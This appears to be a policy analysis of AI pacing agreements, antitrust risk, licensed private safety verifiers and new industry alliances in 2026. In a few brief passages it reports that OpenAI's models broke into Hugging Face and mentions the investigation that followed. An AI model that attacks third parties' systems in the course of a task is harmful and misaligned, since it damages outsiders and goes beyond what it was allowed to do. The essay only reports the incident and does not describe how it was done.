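Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They argue that this makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they ask for triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

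The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports. It alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. According to Tom's Hardware, they say the coordination began in July, when the leading companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure on each of them not to slow down alone.

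The plaintiffs also use the companies' caution against them. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that the government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after he wrote this, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If that argument succeeds, companies will be less willing to ask in public whether a safety agreement is legal.

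The plaintiffs don't deny the danger. Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for a rule, even one that would hurt consumers.

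The evidence for an agreement looks weak. Musk promised nothing in his three words, and Altman's only definite promise was to admit evaluators, which does not by itself delay anything. Courts also require more than similar behaviour by competitors before they infer a secret deal. The weeks of talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be stronger evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. The plaintiffs would also have to show that models would have improved faster without the agreement, and by how much.

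When reporters covered the filing in September, no court had considered the claims, and such cases often take a year or more to get past the first motions. But the case can discourage cooperation even if it fails. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a jury decides that a six-month slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions by a tenth. The damages would be $120 million, or $360 million once tripled, and any one of the companies could have to pay the whole amount. A developer deciding whether to attend a meeting about pacing has to consider that risk and the cost of defending itself.

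### What the officials offered

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was suspicious of calls for an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said, meaning that established companies would use both to keep competitors out. But Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and promised to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

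Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement by the department and the FTC on sharing information about cyber threats. Companies had been reluctant to warn one another about attacks for fear of antitrust claims. The agencies said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause problems, because a warning about malicious software reveals little about prices, costs or business plans. The following year Congress added a legal exemption for such sharing, initially for ten years.

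A similar statement on AI would help the Forum's members share jailbreaks with less involvement from lawyers. It would help much less with an agreement on pace, which concerns the plans that the agencies told companies to leave out in 2014. Agency guidance also does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, though judges may find it persuasive. The same is true of the department's business reviews, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. A favourable review would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

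The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in September, but it does not seem to have removed the antitrust risk since then. Lawyers were still advising developers on how to limit that risk on 3 November (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*).

### Whether rivals need an exemption

Former Biden administration officials agree with Ferguson that AI companies need no special treatment. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, says existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former antitrust division head, says companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have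 also questioned the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

There is good evidence that most kinds of safety work need no new antitrust exemption. The Frontier Model Forum's members share security information, and Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Neither effort required a new exemption, although the Forum's agreement took a year of preparation, including legal work. Embedded evaluators do not require one either.

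Kanter's argument is weaker when applied to pace. A car maker can fit better brakes without asking its competitors, and customers may pay more for them. But if the danger comes partly from the race between developers, one that slows down alone may fall behind while the others carry on. Guidance can't protect an agreement to slow down from private lawsuits, so rivals who want such an agreement do need an exemption or a law.

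The charge that an exemption would protect incumbents is also serious. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that when Anthropic admits evaluators and then asks governments to impose them on everyone, it raises its rivals' costs. The article cites Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists", which describes cases where people with moral reasons and people with commercial ones support the same restriction. In the invented example, an immediate stop transferred money from the follower to the leader, but a limit on capability did the opposite. Whether pacing protects the leading companies therefore depends on its terms, and Ferguson would be right to be suspicious of an exemption that let those companies settle the terms in private.

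Congress could write a narrower antitrust exemption that expires after a year or two. It could require the companies to admit any developer that meets the definition of frontier, meet with an official present, and publish what they agree. These conditions would protect followers and customers better than a general waiver, but they would also make agreement slower. No exemption could make Meta join or stop a member from secretly training faster than it had promised.

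Amodei's preferred solution makes an exemption less important. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he wrote that the most effective way to pace development is regulation that covers every frontier company in the United States, including the unwilling ones. If Congress required a wait of 60 days before a new model could help to build the next, the companies would not need to agree on anything, and none of them could be sued just for obeying. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Either bill would in practice need the signature of a President who has called the danger a hoax, so for now the companies can slow down separately or agree to do it together and risk being sued.

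## Several bodies instead of one: licensed verifiers and rival alliances

If Congress does not impose a common rule, AI developers could still avoid much of the bargaining by using different bodies. For example, a cautious company could use a strict verifier, and an open-weight developer could use one that specialises in open models. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposed such a system in 2025, and California enacted a much weaker version in September 2026. In the second half of 2026, companies outside the large developers' clubs also began forming their own alliances.

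### A market for private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Some commissioners would be officials who know about AI, and Congress and the President would appoint the others. The commission would have no general power to make rules. Each private body would write its own safety and security standards and audit its clients against them once a year. Developers could choose any licensed body or none.

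Much of the idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, every company must choose a private regulator. Ball makes joining voluntary, so he needs to offer a reward, which is protection from some lawsuits. Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and damage, for harm that somebody else caused by misusing its model. If a swindler used the model to empty people's bank accounts, the victims could sue the swindler but not the developer.

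Ball points out that people who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also fears that without such protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards. The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests and watch for suspicious use, while a phone company can do little about what callers say. Developers would remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, so the protection would not have covered OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face.

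A developer could lose its protection in three ways. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the body's standards. The commission could revoke the licence of a body that had been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations. Every developer that used that body would then lose protection at once.

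The liability protection is worth little if courts would rarely hold developers liable anyway. It is worth most to developers whose models people are likely to misuse, so without strict audits the system could attract the worst performers, as Responsible Care did. Ball suggests softer versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents that cause less than $500 million of property damage.

### What California enacted

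Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored SB 813, and an early version of the bill resembled his plan. Legislators then removed most of the incentives for developers to take part, as the successive drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The table compares that early version with the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

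| | Early version of SB 813 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | The Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| What verifiers do | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Assess risks, and report their methods each year to the agency and the Legislature |
| What a developer gains | Courts presume that it took reasonable care, unless the injured person proves otherwise | Courts can consider an audit as relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case |

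A later draft would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. A 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law contains neither the commission nor the assessments.

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for approving verifiers, which the law calls independent verification organisations. It must also decide how to suspend or remove them, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. A verifier may charge clients market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency, but the companies have no vote and so cannot block the criteria.

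SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verifier. The state senate accepted the final amendments by 37 votes to 0. Unanimous support is easier to win for a bill that imposes no duty on developers and gives them no immunity. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and the first of its kind in the country.

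The duties in AB 1405 fall on auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state to sell the AI audits the bill covers after 1 January 2029. Registered auditors may not look for a job with a client during an audit, and those who break the rules can lose their registration. An earlier, stricter draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for a year after an audit and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the year before it.

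The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that the scheme in an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Even the lower figure exceeds the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors a year before California's deadline for its criteria and two years before registration becomes compulsory. If SAFA also certifies auditors, an auditor might need approval from both California and SAFA, which could disagree about whether it is independent.

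### Why several bodies can decide more easily

In the testing example, a single body that needs the agreement of all five developers can adopt only rules below 4 weeks. If the developers that want 2 and 4 weeks join one body and those that want 6, 8 and 12 join another, the second body can unanimously adopt any rule below 12 weeks, because it doesn't need the consent of the first body's members.

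The developers also get rules closer to what they want. If the first body chooses 3 weeks and the second 8, the gaps between the rules and the developers' wishes add up to 8 weeks. In a single body, a majority could impose a common rule of 6 weeks, and the gaps would add up to 14 weeks. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, separate bodies reduce both decision-making costs and the external costs that members impose on one another.

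This calculation leaves out everyone except the developers. The five models get an average of 6 weeks of testing under either arrangement, but with two bodies, two of the models get only 3 weeks. If those models belong to the developers that take the most risks, the public may be worse off even though every developer is happier. The stricter body may also lose members if shorter tests let companies in the other body reach customers five weeks earlier.

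Ball expects different bodies to suit different products as well as different attitudes to risk. One might specialise in start-ups that build agents from other companies' models, and another in biological models or robotics. Open-weight developers could have standards that don't rely on monitoring users or recalling a model. Differences between products are a stronger argument for several bodies than differences in caution, because an open-weight developer may need different tests to make its product equally safe.

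Some decisions would still apply to everyone. The commission would have to decide which bodies to license, and if it refused to license lenient ones, developers would lobby over how strict a body had to be.

### The most lenient verifier that customers believe

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one, but a lenient verifier's approval may not persuade customers. The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping* (2006). In their model, the sponsor of a product or technology needs to convince users who cannot judge its quality themselves. It can choose among certifiers that differ in how much weight they give to users' interests compared with the sponsor's, and it picks the most lenient one whose approval is still enough to persuade users.

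Suppose an AI model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and neither the developer nor its customers know it. Three verifiers can measure the score, but they tell the public only whether the model passed.

| Verifier | Lowest score that passes | Chance that a model passes | Average score of models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 80% | 6 |
| B | 5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| C | 8 | 20% | 9 |

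If customers will buy a model when they expect a score of at least 6, the developer chooses A. If they want at least 7, A's certificate is no longer enough and the developer has to use B. If they want at least 8, the developer has to use C. Customers in this example know how lenient A is, so those who buy a model certified by A knowingly accept the risk.

Lerner and Tirole's model also implies that a sponsor with a stronger product can use a more lenient verifier. Suppose customers want 7 points but add 1.5 for a developer they already trust. That developer can use A, while an unknown one needs the stricter B. A certificate from a lenient verifier therefore doesn't always indicate a poor product.

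The next table shows the developer's expected earnings if customers want a score of 6 and a model that reaches the market brings in 100. In the last two rows, a model causes 20 in damages for each point its score falls below 10.

| Conditions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, and customers see only the certificate | **80** | 50 | 20 |
| The law forbids passing a model that scores below 5 | **50** | **50** | 20 |
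| Verifiers publish the scores | **40** | **40** | 20 |
| The developer pays half the damages | **48** | 37.5 | 18 |
| The developer pays all the damages | 16 | **25** | 16 |

A legal minimum of 5 forces A to become as strict as B, so the developer gains nothing by choosing A. A minimum of 2 would change nothing. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, prevents developers from going without a verifier but cannot by itself stop them from choosing a lenient one.

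Published scores also remove A's advantage. A model that scores 3 still passes A's test, but customers can see the score and don't buy it. Publication works less well when the model endangers people other than the customer. A company may be content with a coding model that works reliably in its own offices, even if criminals could use the same model to attack a hospital.

Liability makes B the developer's best choice because the developer now wants to keep its most dangerous models off the market. This works only if liability is high enough, and a developer that pays only half the damages still prefers A. This is a problem for Ball's plan, because protection from lawsuits gives developers a reason to join a private body but also removes one of their reasons to choose a strict one. If every verifier's certificate gave full protection, A would again be the developer's best choice, as in the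 first row of the table.

Ball anticipated a race to the bottom, and his main safeguard against it is the rule that all of a negligent body's clients lose protection. In the example, A earns the developer 30 more than B. If losing protection would cost the developer 200 and B's licence is safe, B is the better choice only when A has more than a 15 per cent chance of losing its licence. The threat may also weaken as A gains clients. If A certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct.

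Forum shopping happens in practice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could approach several rating agencies and use the most favourable ratings. Trout notes that critics of using insurers as private regulators have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, and some that encouraged policyholders to hide information. Ball's private bodies would also have to win clients.

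SB 813 allows the same problem. The agency must consider a verifier's expertise and independence, but the law doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be before a verifier has to object. A, B and C could all qualify if their staff were competent and independent. The agency may identify demanding standards with the help of its working groups, but a developer that dislikes them can go without a verifier.

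### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, about two dozen organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members included Adobe, Cloudflare, Intel, BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

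The alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Organisations would report attacks, misbehaviour and near misses in confidence. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and identify recurring failures among its members. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the text for comment.

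The alliance published this proposal eight days after its launch, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members took twenty months to sign their information-sharing agreement. The comparison is too favourable to the alliance, because five organisations led the drafting and the other members had not yet agreed to send it anything. Still, a small group wrote a text first and let others decide whether to use it, much as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol.

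Jensen Huang opposes a federal regulator and slower development, but Nvidia evidently doesn't reject every common safety measure. A system for reporting incidents doesn't threaten its chip sales and may make customers more confident about using AI agents.

The alliance's membership overlaps with that of the older bodies. Amazon and Microsoft are contributing software to the alliance and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and the Agentic AI Foundation. Cloudflare is also a leading member of the foundation. These companies could share information between the groups if confidentiality rules let them. But in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, the victim might report to SAFE while OpenAI reported to the Forum, so each body would have only one party's account.

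### Companies that use AI

Businesses that buy AI formed another group, America's AI Deployer Council, which began on 19 November 2026 with seven members: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They argue that Washington has consulted the developers but not the companies that put AI into everyday use (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). The council also wants to persuade a sceptical public of AI's benefits.

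John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. An airline could therefore keep using a model after its developer had reported a serious fault in it to the government. Bailey also worried that suddenly shutting down a model for safety reasons could create new dangers for a company that relies on it in a critical system.

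Deployers thus want something different from both developers and safety campaigners. The companies that backed the Paris call promised to shut systems down when something goes wrong, while an airline might want a week's notice and a replacement first. If a body like the Frontier Model Forum admitted deployers, it would learn more about how models fail in practice, but it would also have another conflict of interest to settle.

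None of the council's seven members belongs to the Forum, but JPMorgan helped found the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which shares information about threats to services such as banking, energy and water. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is expanding the alliance to deal with AI, and the effort has reached more than 40 companies, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*, a Reuters report from August. In July the government started its own programme, Gold Eagle, in which developers, infrastructure operators and federal agencies share software weaknesses that AI models find.

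The deployers could make forum shopping harder, because they are the customers a certificate has to convince. In the example, they could push a developer from A to B by asking for an expected score of 7. A large bank can afford experts who know how strict each verifier is. But the bank would be looking after its own interests, so it has good reason to ask whether a model might leak its clients' data and less reason to ask whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

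### Duplication and the people outside

Using several bodies also multiplies costs. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing through OpenAI's service, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. If three verifiers each repeated the work, they would need about $1.2 million in computing alone. If they all depended on the developer for free computing and models, they might also miss the same problems.

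To limit repetition, SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had for similar purposes. This saves money but makes the first auditor matter more, because a developer that can reuse a lenient audit everywhere needs to find only one lenient auditor.

Incident reports lose value when organisations send them to different places. Suppose twelve companies have similar near misses with an AI agent, and an analyst needs to see five such cases to recognise a pattern. If the reports are spread evenly over four bodies, each receives three and no analyst recognises the pattern. The Forum, SAFE, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure and Gold Eagle could avoid this by using a common format and sharing reports with each other, which would be far easier to agree on than a common limit on risk.

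Ball replies that competition lets society discover which methods of supervision work. This is plausible for frequent failures such as fraud, where a verifier's record soon becomes informative, but catastrophes are too rare to reveal quickly which verifiers are better. If a lenient verifier's clients have a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a strict one's have 0.5 per cent, the lenient one has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, compared with 98 per cent for the strict one. Customers could easily conclude that the strict verifier's extra demands were unnecessary.

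People outside the industry have no choice of verifier. Hugging Face did not choose how OpenAI tested its agents, and a hospital hit by a cyberattack did not choose who certified the model behind it. Under Ball's plan, the hospital also could not sue a certified developer for the attacker's misuse of the model, and the attacker might be impossible to find. Separate bodies are therefore easier to defend for product quality, technical methods and customers' own risks than for dangers to the public. For those dangers, a legal minimum could apply to every verifier and still let developers choose among stricter standards, but it would require agreement on what the minimum should be. Ball would deny his commission broad power to make rules, and California's legislators passed SB 813 without requiring any developer to meet a minimum standard.
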